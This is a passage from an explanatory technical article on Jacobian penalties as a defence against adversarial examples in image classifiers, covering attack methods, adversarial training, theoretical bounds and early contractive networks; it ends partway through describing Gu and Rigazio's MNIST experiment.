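# Jacobian penalties as a defence against adversarial examples

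## What are a classifier's Jacobian and an adversarial attack?

A Jacobian penalty is a term in a neural network's training loss that grows with the sensitivity of the network's outputs to small changes in its inputs, so training favours less sensitive networks. It is mainly used to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly, so that the network misclassifies them. Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio proposed an early form in 2014, in a design called the Deep Contractive Network, and other researchers have revised the idea several times since. Most of the experiments use small image classifiers trained on two standard datasets, MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes).

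### From pixels to a loss

An image classifier takes a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them. The network computes one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

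Suppose a toy classifier with two inputs and three classes produces logits of 4, 1 and 0 at some input. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the classifier picks class 1. If class 1 is correct, the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the correct class's probability, is about 0.066. Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights to make this loss small on average over the training images.

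The margin is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, here 4 − 1 = 3. A negative margin means a misclassification. The margin's size depends on the scale of the logits: multiplying every logit by ten would raise it to 30 and nearly eliminate the loss without changing the classifier's decision at any input. So we can learn little from a large margin until we know how fast the logits change with the input.

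### The Jacobian as a table of sensitivities

That rate of change is what the Jacobian records. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, define it as the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the inputs, with one row per class and one column per input. For a small change δ to the input,

new logits ≈ old logits + J δ,

where J is the Jacobian at the starting input and the error shrinks with the square of the change. Let the toy classifier have this Jacobian:

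| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of class 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Logit of class 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Logit of class 3 | −1 | 0 |

Increasing input 1 by 0.1 raises the logit of class 1 by 0.1, lowers the logit of class 3 by 0.1 and doesn't change the logit of class 2. The same kind of table for a CIFAR-10 classifier has 10 rows and 3,072 columns.

Two norms each reduce such a table to a single number. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here √(1 + 1 + 1) = √3, or about 1.73. It measures overall sensitivity. For a step of length 1 in a random direction, the squared distance the logits move is on average the squared Frobenius norm divided by the number of inputs, which is 3/2 in the toy case. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a step, so it measures sensitivity in the worst direction. A step of length 1 along input 1 moves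 the logits by (1, 0, −1), a distance of √2. The same step along input 2 moves them by only 1, and no step of that length combining the two inputs moves them more than √2, so the spectral norm is √2, or about 1.41. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so reducing it also limits the worst case, though loosely.

The toy classifier is linear, so its Jacobian is the same everywhere. A real network's Jacobian differs from one input to the next, and a small Jacobian at a photograph does not rule out a large one a short distance away. (A limit on sensitivity that holds throughout a region is called a Lipschitz constant.)

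### Adversarial examples and perturbation budgets

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change, in Euclidean length, that would make a network assign a chosen wrong label to an image while keeping all pixel values in the valid range. On one small MNIST network, an average distortion of 0.058 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) was enough to reduce accuracy on the training images to zero. Larger random noise, at 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors on the same network. The direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size, so testing a classifier with random noise is a very poor way to measure its resistance to an attacker.

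To compare defences, researchers fix a perturbation budget ε, the largest change the attacker may make, and a norm to measure it. The L2 norm is Euclidean length. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single input, so under an L∞ budget the attacker can change every input at once, as long as none changes by more than ε. The usual L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level scale of a digital image. If all 3,072 inputs change by that much, the L2 length of the change is about 1.74. This is well above 0.5, a common L2 budget for the same images, so robust accuracies under the two budgets are not comparable.

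The choice of norm can change which wrong class is closest. In the toy example, lowering input 1 by 2 gives classes 1 and 3 equal scores, and this change has an L2 and L∞ norm of 2. Lowering input 1 by 1.5 and raising input 2 by 1.5 gives classes 1 and 2 equal scores, with an L2 norm of 2.12 but an L∞ norm of only 1.5. An attacker should therefore target class 3 if the L2 norm is limited and class 2 if the L∞ norm is limited.

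Most evaluations assume a white-box attacker, who knows the network's architecture and weights and can compute any gradient. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, a survey by Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), describes a black-box attacker as one who can only submit inputs and observe the outputs. The survey also distinguishes targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong class, from untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong class.

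### The attacks, roughly from weakest to strongest

**FGSM**, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keep only the sign of each entry, and move every input by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x).

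FGSM works because many tiny changes add up. If a linear unit has *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the step shifts its output by ε·*m*·*n*. This shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than ε. In the toy classifier, FGSM lowers input 1 and raises input 2, and it succeeds as soon as ε passes 1.5, the true minimum. On a nonlinear network, a single straight step can miss adversarial examples.

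Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced **DeepFool**, which looks for the nearest decision boundary instead of changing the input by a fixed amount. It treats the network as linear around the current point and calculates the distance to the boundary with each rival class by dividing the gap between the two logits by the length of the difference between their Jacobian rows. It then steps to the closest boundary, recomputes the Jacobian there, and repeats until the label changes. For the toy classifier, the distances are 3/√2 = 2.12 to class 2 and 4/2 = 2 to class 3, which match the L2 perturbation sizes above. On MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, FGSM needed perturbations roughly four to five times as large as DeepFool's, so measuring robustness with FGSM would have overstated it by about that factor.

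**PGD**, projected gradient descent, repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size, moving the result back inside the budget whenever it falls outside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that an attacker who relies on gradients will rarely do much better than PGD. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from a handful of images and does not rule out rare points with higher loss.

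The **Carlini-Wagner attack** goes back to searching for the smallest distortion, but with a much more careful optimiser. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimise the size of the perturbation plus a constant times a term that reaches zero once the target class's logit exceeds all others. They choose the constant by bisection. Working on logits turned out to be important. Cross-entropy, which earlier work had mostly suggested, did worst of the seven objectives they compared. Their attack found adversarial examples for every image they tried on networks protected by defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

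**AutoAttack** is an ensemble of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined two versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, a minimal-distortion attack called FAB, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. They included Square Attack partly to catch gradient masking, in which a network's gradients are useless to an attack although adversarial examples still lie nearby. When they ran the ensemble on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, and by more than ten percentage points for 13.

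The ranking is only rough, since DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner minimise distortion while FGSM and PGD work within a budget. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network illustrates the differences. It classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. At an L∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, 45.8% under twenty steps, and 46.8% under PGD on the Carlini-Wagner objective. In Croce and Hein's later test of the published model, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 44.04%. Even on this network, which is truly robust, measured accuracy was about ten points lower under twenty-step PGD than under FGSM.

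### Adversarial training, the rival defence

That network owed its robustness to adversarial training, the defence against which any Jacobian penalty has to be judged. Adversarial training attacks the network during training and teaches it the right answers on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as choosing the weights that minimise the highest loss an attacker can reach within the budget. In practice, each training step runs PGD on the current batch of images and then updates the weights using the perturbed copies.

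Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained an MNIST network with FGSM, which takes less computation, and cut its error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Such results may not carry over to other attacks, because they use the same attack for training and testing. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with large perturbation budgets resisted FGSM but had no robustness to PGD.

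Training against PGD takes a lot of computation, because seven attack steps add seven forward and backward passes through the network to every weight update. It also lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images classified correctly. The same architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with training against PGD. These two drawbacks are a large part of why a penalty that needs no attack during training is appealing. But when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, broke most of the defences they examined from one 2018 conference, their attacks did not invalidate what Mądry and colleagues had claimed about adversarial training. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, still count it among the most effective defences.

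### Two ways of reporting robustness

Papers on defences report robustness in two main ways. Average minimal distortion is the mean size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Different papers often measure this size in different units. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues divide each perturbation's L2 length by the image's before averaging, while Szegedy and colleagues give a root-mean-square change per pixel. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after a stated attack, with perturbations limited to a stated size.

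The average perturbation needed and robust accuracy at a fixed budget can disagree about which defence is better. Suppose that under defence A half the images need a perturbation of 0.1 to be misclassified and the other half need 1.9, while under defence B every image needs 0.6. A has the higher average, 1.0 against 0.6. At a budget of 0.5, however, B has 100% robust accuracy and A only 50%. At a budget of 1.0, A still has 50% but B has 0%. A few very well protected images can raise the average, and robust accuracy at one budget doesn't show how a defence performs at others.

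In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) argue for reporting the whole curve of robust accuracy against budget. Each point is the share of images whose minimal distortion exceeds that budget, and the area under the curve is the average minimal distortion, with misclassified images counted as zero. The curves of different defences do cross in practice. When the team varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

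Current practice still mostly uses a single budget. Yu and colleagues describe AutoAttack as the community standard and use it at an L∞ budget of 8/255. *Auto-ART* (2026) took ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, and their robust accuracy at that budget ranges from 43.21% to 70.69%.

Every such figure is an upper bound, because a failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists. Scionis and colleagues' ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack under L2 on 12 of 13 held-out defences. An attack's performance also depends on the software used to run it. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) scored attacks by how close they came to the best result of any attack in their pool. AutoAttack's self-tuning PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one code library and 26% in another.

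## Why should a smaller Jacobian make a classifier harder to fool?

An attacker fools a classifier by changing the input until a rival class's logit overtakes the correct class's. The Jacobian determines how fast the gap between the two logits can close as the input changes, so a smaller Jacobian should force the attacker to make a larger change. This argument takes a few lines of algebra, which also show most of its weak points.

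### From the Taylor expansion to a distance

Let z_c be the logit of the correct class, z_k the logit of a rival, and J_c and J_k their rows in the Jacobian. To first order, a small change δ to the input gives

new gap ≈ (z_c − z_k) + (J_c − J_k) · δ.

The label changes when the gap reaches zero. Among all changes of a given Euclidean length, the one pointing directly against J_c − J_k closes the gap fastest, at a rate of ‖J_c − J_k‖ per unit of length. The distance to the rival class is therefore approximately

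d_k = (z_c − z_k) / ‖J_c − J_k‖,

and the smallest d_k over all rivals, d*, is the first-order estimate of the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier. DeepFool uses this formula at every step. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derive it geometrically: in a linear classifier, flat boundaries enclose the region belonging to a class, and the smallest adversarial change is the perpendicular from the input to the nearest boundary.

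Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, turn this into a statement about the whole Jacobian. For any two vectors, the squared length of their difference is at most twice the sum of their squared lengths, so

‖J_c − J_k‖² ≤ 2(‖J_c‖² + ‖J_k‖²).

The two squared lengths on the right are part of the squared Frobenius norm, which adds up the squared lengths of all the rows. Every denominator is therefore at most √2 ‖J‖_F. Every numerator is at least the margin. Hence

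d* ≥ margin / (√2 ‖J‖_F).

The toy classifier from the previous section has logits of 4, 1 and 0 and Jacobian rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Its first-order distance is 2.0, to class 3. The bound gives only 3 / (√2 × √3) = 1.22, because it takes its numerator from class 2, although class 3 is nearer, and its denominator counts all three rows when only two matter. The second problem gets worse as the number of classes grows. With 1,000 classes, equal gaps, and rows that are equally long and mutually perpendicular, the bound is about 32 times smaller than the first-order distance.

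According to Jakubovitz and Giryes, minimising the cross-entropy loss increases the numerator of the bound, and the Jacobian penalty decreases the denominator. A linear classifier's Jacobian is its weight matrix, so, as Hoffman and colleagues point out, the penalty reduces to ordinary L2 weight decay, which is known to increase the margins of linear models. In a deep network the two penalties differ, and only the Jacobian penalty directly penalises the outputs' sensitivity to the input.

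### Two ways to change the penalty without changing the distance

Suppose we halve all the toy classifier's logits at every input. The Jacobian also halves, so its squared Frobenius norm drops from 3 to 0.75. But the classifier is exactly as easy to fool as before, because the margin halves too, which leaves the distance at 2.0 and the bound at 1.22.

Training can still favour this useless change. Halving the logits raises the cross-entropy from 0.066 to 0.306, but a penalty of 0.2 times the squared Frobenius norm falls from 0.60 to 0.15, so the total loss falls from 0.67 to 0.46. Cross-entropy stops the logits from shrinking to zero, but part of any reduction in the Jacobian may still be rescaling. A small Jacobian norm is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the margin is reported with it.

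The second change has the opposite effect. It adds (5, 0) to every row of the toy Jacobian, making the rows (6, 0), (5, 1) and (4, 0). This is the same as adding five times input 1 to every logit. At any given input, all the logits shift by the same amount, so the gaps between them, the softmax probabilities and the decisions don't change. The distance is still 2.0, but the squared Frobenius norm rises from 3 to 78 and the bound drops to 0.24.

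This is the case for penalising differences between rows instead of the rows themselves. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, propose a cross-Lipschitz penalty, which averages ‖J_l − J_m‖² over all pairs of classes l and m and over the training points. They stress that adding the same function to every output changes neither this penalty nor the cross-entropy loss. For the toy classifier, the penalty is 16/9 (about 1.78) both before and after adding (5, 0).

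The two penalties are closer relatives than they look. Expanding the squares shows that, for K classes, the cross-Lipschitz penalty at a point equals 2/K times the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian after subtracting the average row from every row. The Jacobian penalty punishes the same quantity (up to that factor) and, in addition, the average row. In a network with a linear last layer, training can remove the average row at no cost in accuracy, by subtracting the mean of the last layer's weight rows from each of them. So the shared gradient is a serious flaw in the bound, but probably a minor one in the penalty. The identity also weakens an argument on the other side. Jakubovitz and Giryes present their penalty as cheaper because it needs K gradients where the cross-Lipschitz penalty needs K(K − 1)/2 differences, but the K gradients are enough to compute both. (They also measured better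 robustness with their own penalty, which the bound alone would not predict.)

### The attacker's norm

The derivation so far measures the attacker's change by its Euclidean length. Under an L∞ budget, the attacker can move every input in whichever direction helps, so the gap closes at a rate equal to the L1 norm of J_c − J_k, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. This is why the toy classifier's nearest rival in L∞ is class 2 and not class 3.

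The same reasoning applies to the loss. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, show that, to first order, an L∞ attack of size ε raises the loss by ε times the L1 norm of the loss gradient, while an L2 attack raises it by ε times the L2 norm. The loss gradient is itself built from row differences:

gradient of the loss = sum over rivals k of p_k (J_k − J_c),

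where p_k is the probability the classifier gives to class k. For the toy classifier the result is (−0.081, 0.047), with an L1 norm of 0.128.

An input-gradient penalty penalises this vector, in which each rival class is weighted by its probability p_k, whereas a Jacobian penalty doesn't use these weights. Rivals with negligible probability therefore have almost no effect on the input-gradient penalty. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues regard this as sensible, because only points near a decision boundary need protection. But a confident classifier has tiny p_k for every rival, however steep its logits are. Multiplying the toy logits by ten reduces the L1 norm of the loss gradient to about two trillionths, but the nearest adversarial example is still at a distance of 2.0. In *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, Wu and Li (2024) give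 this as a reason to prefer the Jacobian, because a small loss makes the loss gradient small while the gradient of the model can still be large.

The Frobenius norm suits L2 attacks, but most benchmarks use L∞, and in the worst case this mismatch matters a lot. The L1 norm of a vector with 3,072 entries can be up to √3072, or about 55, times its L2 norm, with the maximum reached when all the entries are equally large. A network that resists every L2 change up to 0.5 is therefore guaranteed to resist L∞ changes only up to 0.009, or 2.3/255, well short of the usual 8/255.

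In practice, the choice of norm in the penalty seems to matter less. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with penalties on either the L1 or the L2 norm of the loss gradient, and found almost identical trade-offs between accuracy and vulnerability. Whatever the training method, the average L1 norm was nearly proportional to the average L2 norm, as one would expect if the gradient's entries behaved like uncorrelated random numbers of similar size. Reducing one norm therefore reduces the other. However, the attacks in this experiment were very small, at 0.5% of the pixel range, about a sixth of 8/255. The norm may matter more against attacks that change only a few pixels. Jakubovitz and Giryes blame a mismatch of norms for their penalty's weak performance against one such attack on MNIST.

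### Larger images

Even if the two norms are proportional, the ratio between them depends on the size of the image. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that the effect of an L∞ attack on a linear unit grows with the number of inputs, d, but they assume that the average weight stays the same. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that standard initialisation makes weights smaller when a unit has more inputs, with a typical size proportional to 1/√d. An L∞ attack adds up d such weights, so its effect grows as d/√d = √d.

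They prove the same for a broad class of ReLU networks at initialisation, almost regardless of architecture. The L2 norm of each logit's gradient doesn't depend on d, while the L1 norm grows as √d. An untrained network for images 256 pixels wide can therefore have the same Frobenius norm as one for images 32 pixels wide, yet be eight times as sensitive to an L∞ attack. So a target Frobenius norm that works on CIFAR-10 can't simply be reused for larger photographs.

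The proof covers only random weights, so the team also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which adds inputs but no information, and trained networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. Clean accuracy was the same at every size, but the average L1 norm of the loss gradient on test images grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it. Adversarial training with PGD reduced this growth and, when strong enough, removed it, but only at about the strength where clean accuracy began to fall.

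### Noise in the inputs acts as a Jacobian penalty

There is an older route to the same penalty. In Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, the starting point is the common practice of adding a little random noise to each training input. Let the noise ξ have mean zero and variance σ² in each input, with no correlation between inputs, and let the loss be the squared error ‖y(x + ξ) − t‖², where y is the network's output and t the target. Expand each output to second order:

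y_k(x + ξ) ≈ y_k + J_k · ξ + ½ ξᵀ H_k ξ,

where H_k is the matrix of second derivatives of output k. Now square the error and average over the noise. The terms linear in ξ vanish, because the noise has mean zero. The average of (J_k · ξ)² is σ² ‖J_k‖², and the average of ξᵀ H_k ξ is σ² times the trace of H_k. What remains, up to order σ², is

average loss ≈ ‖y − t‖² + σ² ‖J‖_F² + σ² × sum over k of (y_k − t_k) · trace(H_k).

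The middle term is a Jacobian penalty with weight σ². The last term depends on curvature and is awkward because it can be negative. Bishop shows that it vanishes to this order at the minimum of the total loss if the network is sufficiently flexible and trained on enough data. Such a network outputs the average target for each input, so the errors y_k − t_k cancel on average. Neither condition holds exactly for a real network with a finite training set.

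One reason to use the penalty instead of the equivalent noise is that the penalty can be made strong without altering the image. A penalty weight of 0.5 corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of 0.71 in every pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Noise that strong would swamp the image, and the expansion would no longer hold.

The other reason is that the equivalence changes for classifiers. Camuto, Willetts and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*, analyse noise added to the inputs and hidden layers of a network. With squared error they find the plain squared Frobenius norm again, for each layer that receives noise. With cross-entropy, the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits act as weights. For noise in the input alone, the leading term is

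½ σ² × trace(Jᵀ H J), where H = diag(p) − p pᵀ

and p is the vector of class probabilities. Written out, the trace is the sum of p_k p_l ‖J_k − J_l‖² over all pairs of different classes, each pair counted once. Noise with cross-entropy therefore acts like a cross-Lipschitz penalty that fades as the classifier grows confident. In the toy example the trace is 0.15, against a squared Frobenius norm of 3. There are also higher-order terms. Camuto and colleagues found them smaller than the leading term at initialisation and early in training, and networks trained with the explicit penalty had test losses close to those of networks trained with noise.

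### The penalised loss as a stand-in for the robust loss

Adversarial training replaces random noise with the worst perturbation in the budget. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, for small ε, training on an equal mix of clean and attacked images amounts to adding ε/2 times a norm of the loss gradient: the L1 norm for FGSM attacks, the L2 norm for L2 attacks. Wu and Li make the corresponding connection for the Jacobian itself. They start from the robust loss, the worst-case loss that adversarial training minimises, and approximate it to first order. For an L2 attack, the loss then rises by at most ε times the L2 norm of the loss gradient. By the chain rule, that norm is at most the spectral norm of the Jacobian times the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits, which never exceeds √2 for cross-entropy. Replacing the spectral norm with the larger Frobenius norm, and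 using the fact that a ≤ ½ + ½a² for any number a, they obtain

approximate robust loss ≤ ordinary loss + ε/2 + ε ‖J‖_F².

For an L∞ attack, the extra terms become ε times the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries. Minimising the penalised loss should therefore reduce the robust loss, without running any attacks during training.

The upper bound is loose for the toy classifier. With an L2 budget of 1, the bound is 3.57, while the true robust loss is about 0.26. The first-order approximation gives 0.16, which is too low even though the logits are linear, because cross-entropy is curved. Wu and Li acknowledge that the penalty may be too strong and multiply it by an adjustable factor. If that factor is below 1, the penalised loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound, even on the approximation.

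They then bound how much the penalised loss can differ between the training set and new data, which they call the first such result for Jacobian penalties. The proof assumes fully connected ReLU networks with bounded weights, bounded inputs and bounded losses, and no unit whose input is exactly zero. It also requires the average Jacobian norm on the training set to stay below some limit. Lowering that limit shrinks the bound, which supports the penalty, but the bound also grows with √(P/n), where P is the number of weights and n the number of training examples. For their own test network, with about 109,000 weights and 1,000 training images, the bound is well over 100. Guessing among ten classes gives a cross-entropy of only 2.3, so the bound is too loose to be a useful estimate of the gap's size.

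The experimental results are more encouraging. On MNIST, the penalty raised robust accuracy against 20-step PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 from 69.2% to 87.6%, and clean accuracy from 89.5% to 93.6%. With the L1 version of the penalty and an L∞ budget of 0.03, robust accuracy rose from 70.3% to 88.7%. The penalised loss stayed above the loss under PGD throughout the plotted training run. But the model was trained on only 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the MNIST training set, and almost any regularisation helps clean accuracy with so little data. The L∞ budget was also only a tenth of the one Mądry and colleagues use on MNIST.

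### Derivatives at the data points, and around them

Every version of the argument relies on derivatives at the training image, but an adversarial example is a different point. Suppose the gap to a rival class is 3 − 12t² at distance t from the image along some direction, and depends on nothing else. The slope at the image is zero, so the penalty on the row difference is zero and the first-order estimate of the distance to the boundary is infinite, even though the label changes at t = 0.5.

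Hein and Andriushchenko prove that the distance formula gives a true lower bound if ‖J_c − J_k‖ at the image is replaced by its largest value within a radius R, provided the resulting distance doesn't exceed R. One can then choose the R that gives the largest bound. In the example, the largest slope within R is 24R, and the best choice of R guarantees a distance of 0.35. For a linear classifier the bound is exact. For a deep network the maximum over a ball is very hard to compute, so their cross-Lipschitz penalty, like the Jacobian penalty, uses values at the training points as a proxy.

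Jakubovitz and Giryes argue that their penalty also limits the curvature of the decision boundaries, which would narrow this gap. Their argument approximates the second derivatives of each logit by products of its first derivatives. For the toy classifier, this approximation gives non-zero second derivatives even though every logit is linear, so the argument is weak. Their measurements are better evidence. On MNIST, the penalty reduced the average Frobenius norm from 0.14 to 0.03 at the original images, and from 0.19 to 0.055 at images perturbed by DeepFool. The benefit therefore extends beyond the data points, but it is smaller there.

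Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found two further signs of the same problem in their experiments on enlarged CIFAR-10 images. First, as training went on, loss gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, so a small gradient on the training images did not imply a small one on new images. Second, the gradients at the test images were on average only half as large as those at points close by. The researchers suggest that this may be why training against PGD, whose later steps use gradients away from the image, works better than training against a single step.

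## What did the first contractive networks achieve?

Penalties on a network's input derivatives predate the term "adversarial example" by more than twenty years. Researchers first used them to improve accuracy on new, unaltered images. Gu and Rigazio used them as a defence in 2014, and their networks became slightly harder to fool and, in most cases, slightly less accurate.

### Double backpropagation

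In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991), Drucker and Le Cun wanted a character recogniser whose outputs change little when the input changes a little. They added a term to the training loss that depends on the Jacobian, and called the method double backpropagation. A journal paper, *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, followed in 1992.

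Flake and Pearlmutter, in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, give the extra term as the squared length of the gradient of the error with respect to the input. Images that the network already fits well therefore add little to this term, which is now called an input-gradient penalty.

Double backpropagation is named for its two rounds of backpropagation. The first follows an ordinary forward pass and gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The method then treats those forward and backward passes as a single forward pass through a network twice as deep, and backpropagates through it to get the gradient of the penalty with respect to the weights. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019) credits this view to Drucker and Le Cun.

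Weight decay is simpler, but Flake and Pearlmutter explain that it is a poor substitute in nonlinear networks because the size of the weights doesn't determine the size of the derivatives. A sigmoid unit with large weights, for example, is nearly flat over most of its range and extremely steep near the centre. Double backpropagation avoids this problem and, unlike training with noise, needs no random sampling.

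### The contractive autoencoder

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. An encoder turns the input x into a list of features h, and a decoder reconstructs x from h. Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, added a penalty to the reconstruction error:

loss = reconstruction error + λ ‖J_f(x)‖_F²,

where J_f is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the inputs. The penalty makes the encoder contract the space around each training example, so that nearby inputs get similar features.

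On its own, the penalty would favour an encoder that gives every input the same features. The reconstruction error prevents this, because the decoder needs the features to tell inputs apart. The encoder could still lower the penalty by shrinking all its features if the decoder scaled them back up, just as a classifier can lower it by halving its logits. Rifai and colleagues prevented this by making the decoder use the transpose of the encoder's weight matrix.

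For a sigmoid encoder the penalty has a closed form. The slope of a sigmoid whose output is h_i is h_i(1 − h_i), so the derivative of feature i with respect to input j is h_i(1 − h_i)W_ij. Squaring and summing gives

‖J_f(x)‖_F² = sum over i of (h_i(1 − h_i))² × sum over j of W_ij².

Computing the penalty takes about as long as computing the reconstruction error. Training can lower it by shrinking the weights, as weight decay does, or by pushing features towards 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is flat. The factor (h_i(1 − h_i))² is about 28 times smaller at h_i = 0.05 than at h_i = 0.5.

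Most of the contractive autoencoder's units saturated during training. On MNIST, with 1,000 features, 86% of them were below 0.05 or above 0.95, against 13% with weight decay. Its average Jacobian norm was about a seventh of the weight-decay model's. Rifai and colleagues then used each encoder as the starting point for a classifier. Test error was 1.14% with the contractive penalty, 1.68% with weight decay and 1.78% with neither. An autoencoder trained on inputs with Gaussian noise came close, at 1.18%.

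These results cover only accuracy on clean inputs. The team also measured the Jacobians before supervised training, so the small norms describe the encoders, not the finished classifiers.

### The Deep Contractive Network

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, first tried to clean the images before classifying them. They trained an autoencoder to turn adversarial images back into the originals, and it corrected at least 90% of the errors, even on adversarial examples made for a different network. But the autoencoder and the classifier together form one longer network, which an attacker can also target. This combined network was easier to fool than the classifier alone. With their convolutional network as the classifier, the average distortion needed to fool the system fell from 0.095 to 0.038.

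They concluded that the classifier itself should learn to ignore small changes, and that training should judge this at the final output. The loss they wanted was

classification loss + λ ‖∂y/∂x‖_F,

where y is the network's output. This is a penalty on the end-to-end Jacobian (with the norm unsquared). They rejected it as too expensive. Backpropagation differentiates one number at a time, so an exact Jacobian needs a backward pass for every output, and training must then differentiate through all of those passes. (Hoffman and colleagues later found an estimate that adds only about 30% to training time on a small network.) Gu and Rigazio instead penalised each layer separately:

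classification loss + sum over layers j of λ_j ‖∂h_j/∂h_{j−1}‖_F,

where h_j is the output of layer j and h_0 is the image.

Each layer's Jacobian has a closed form like the contractive autoencoder's. In a ReLU layer, each unit's slope is 0 or 1, so the squared norm of the Jacobian is the sum of the squared weights of the active units. The layer-wise penalty on a ReLU network is therefore close to weight decay that skips inactive units.

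### Why penalising each layer is harsher

The end-to-end Jacobian is the product of the layers' Jacobians, so its norm is at most the product of their norms. Small layer norms therefore guarantee a small end-to-end norm, but the end-to-end norm can be small even when a layer's norm is large.

Take a linear network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

W₁ = diag(10, 1), W₂ = (0, 1).

The first layer multiplies input 1 by 10, and the second layer discards the result. The end-to-end Jacobian is W₂W₁ = (0, 1), with a norm of 1. The first layer's norm is √101, about 10.05, and nearly all of it comes from input 1, which has no effect on the output. A layer-wise penalty is therefore large mainly because of a weight that adds nothing to an end-to-end penalty.

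In this example the penalty does no harm, because training can reduce the unused 10 to zero without changing the output. It does harm when the network needs a hidden unit for only some images. A unit that helps to separate 3s from 8s may also be active on images of 1s, where later layers don't use it. The layer-wise penalty counts the unit's weights on those images too, so it discourages a feature that the network needs for 3s and 8s. Gu and Rigazio acknowledge that their penalty "limits the capacity of the neural network" and might not lead to the best solution of the end-to-end problem.

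Szegedy and colleagues had already suggested penalising an upper bound on each layer's Lipschitz constant, and their figures show how loose layer-by-layer bounds can be. For a well-known eight-layer ImageNet classifier, they calculated a bound of between 2.75 and 11 for each layer. The product of these bounds would allow the network to stretch a perturbation by a factor of about 790,000, before counting its normalisation layers. They point out that small enough bounds would rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds don't show that any exist.

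### The MNIST experiment

Gu and Rigazio trained four MNIST classifiers with and without the layer-wise penalty. N100-100-10 and N200-200-10 are ReLU networks with two hidden layers, which have 100 units each in the first network and 200 each in the second. AE400-10 is built on an autoencoder, and ConvNet has two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer and a softmax layer. They trained the penalised versions until their accuracy nearly matched that of the unpenalised ones.

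The attack is Szegedy and colleagues' search for the smallest perturbation r, which in practice minimises

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, wrong label).

A smaller c allows larger perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues searched for the best c for every image. To save time, Gu and Rigazio used a single c for each model, chosen to give the least total distortion while fooling the model on at least 99% of the images. Because the attack had to succeed this often, the benefit of a defence could appear only as higher distortion. A shared c also means that easily fooled images can receive larger perturbations than they need, so the average distortions probably overstate the true minimum.

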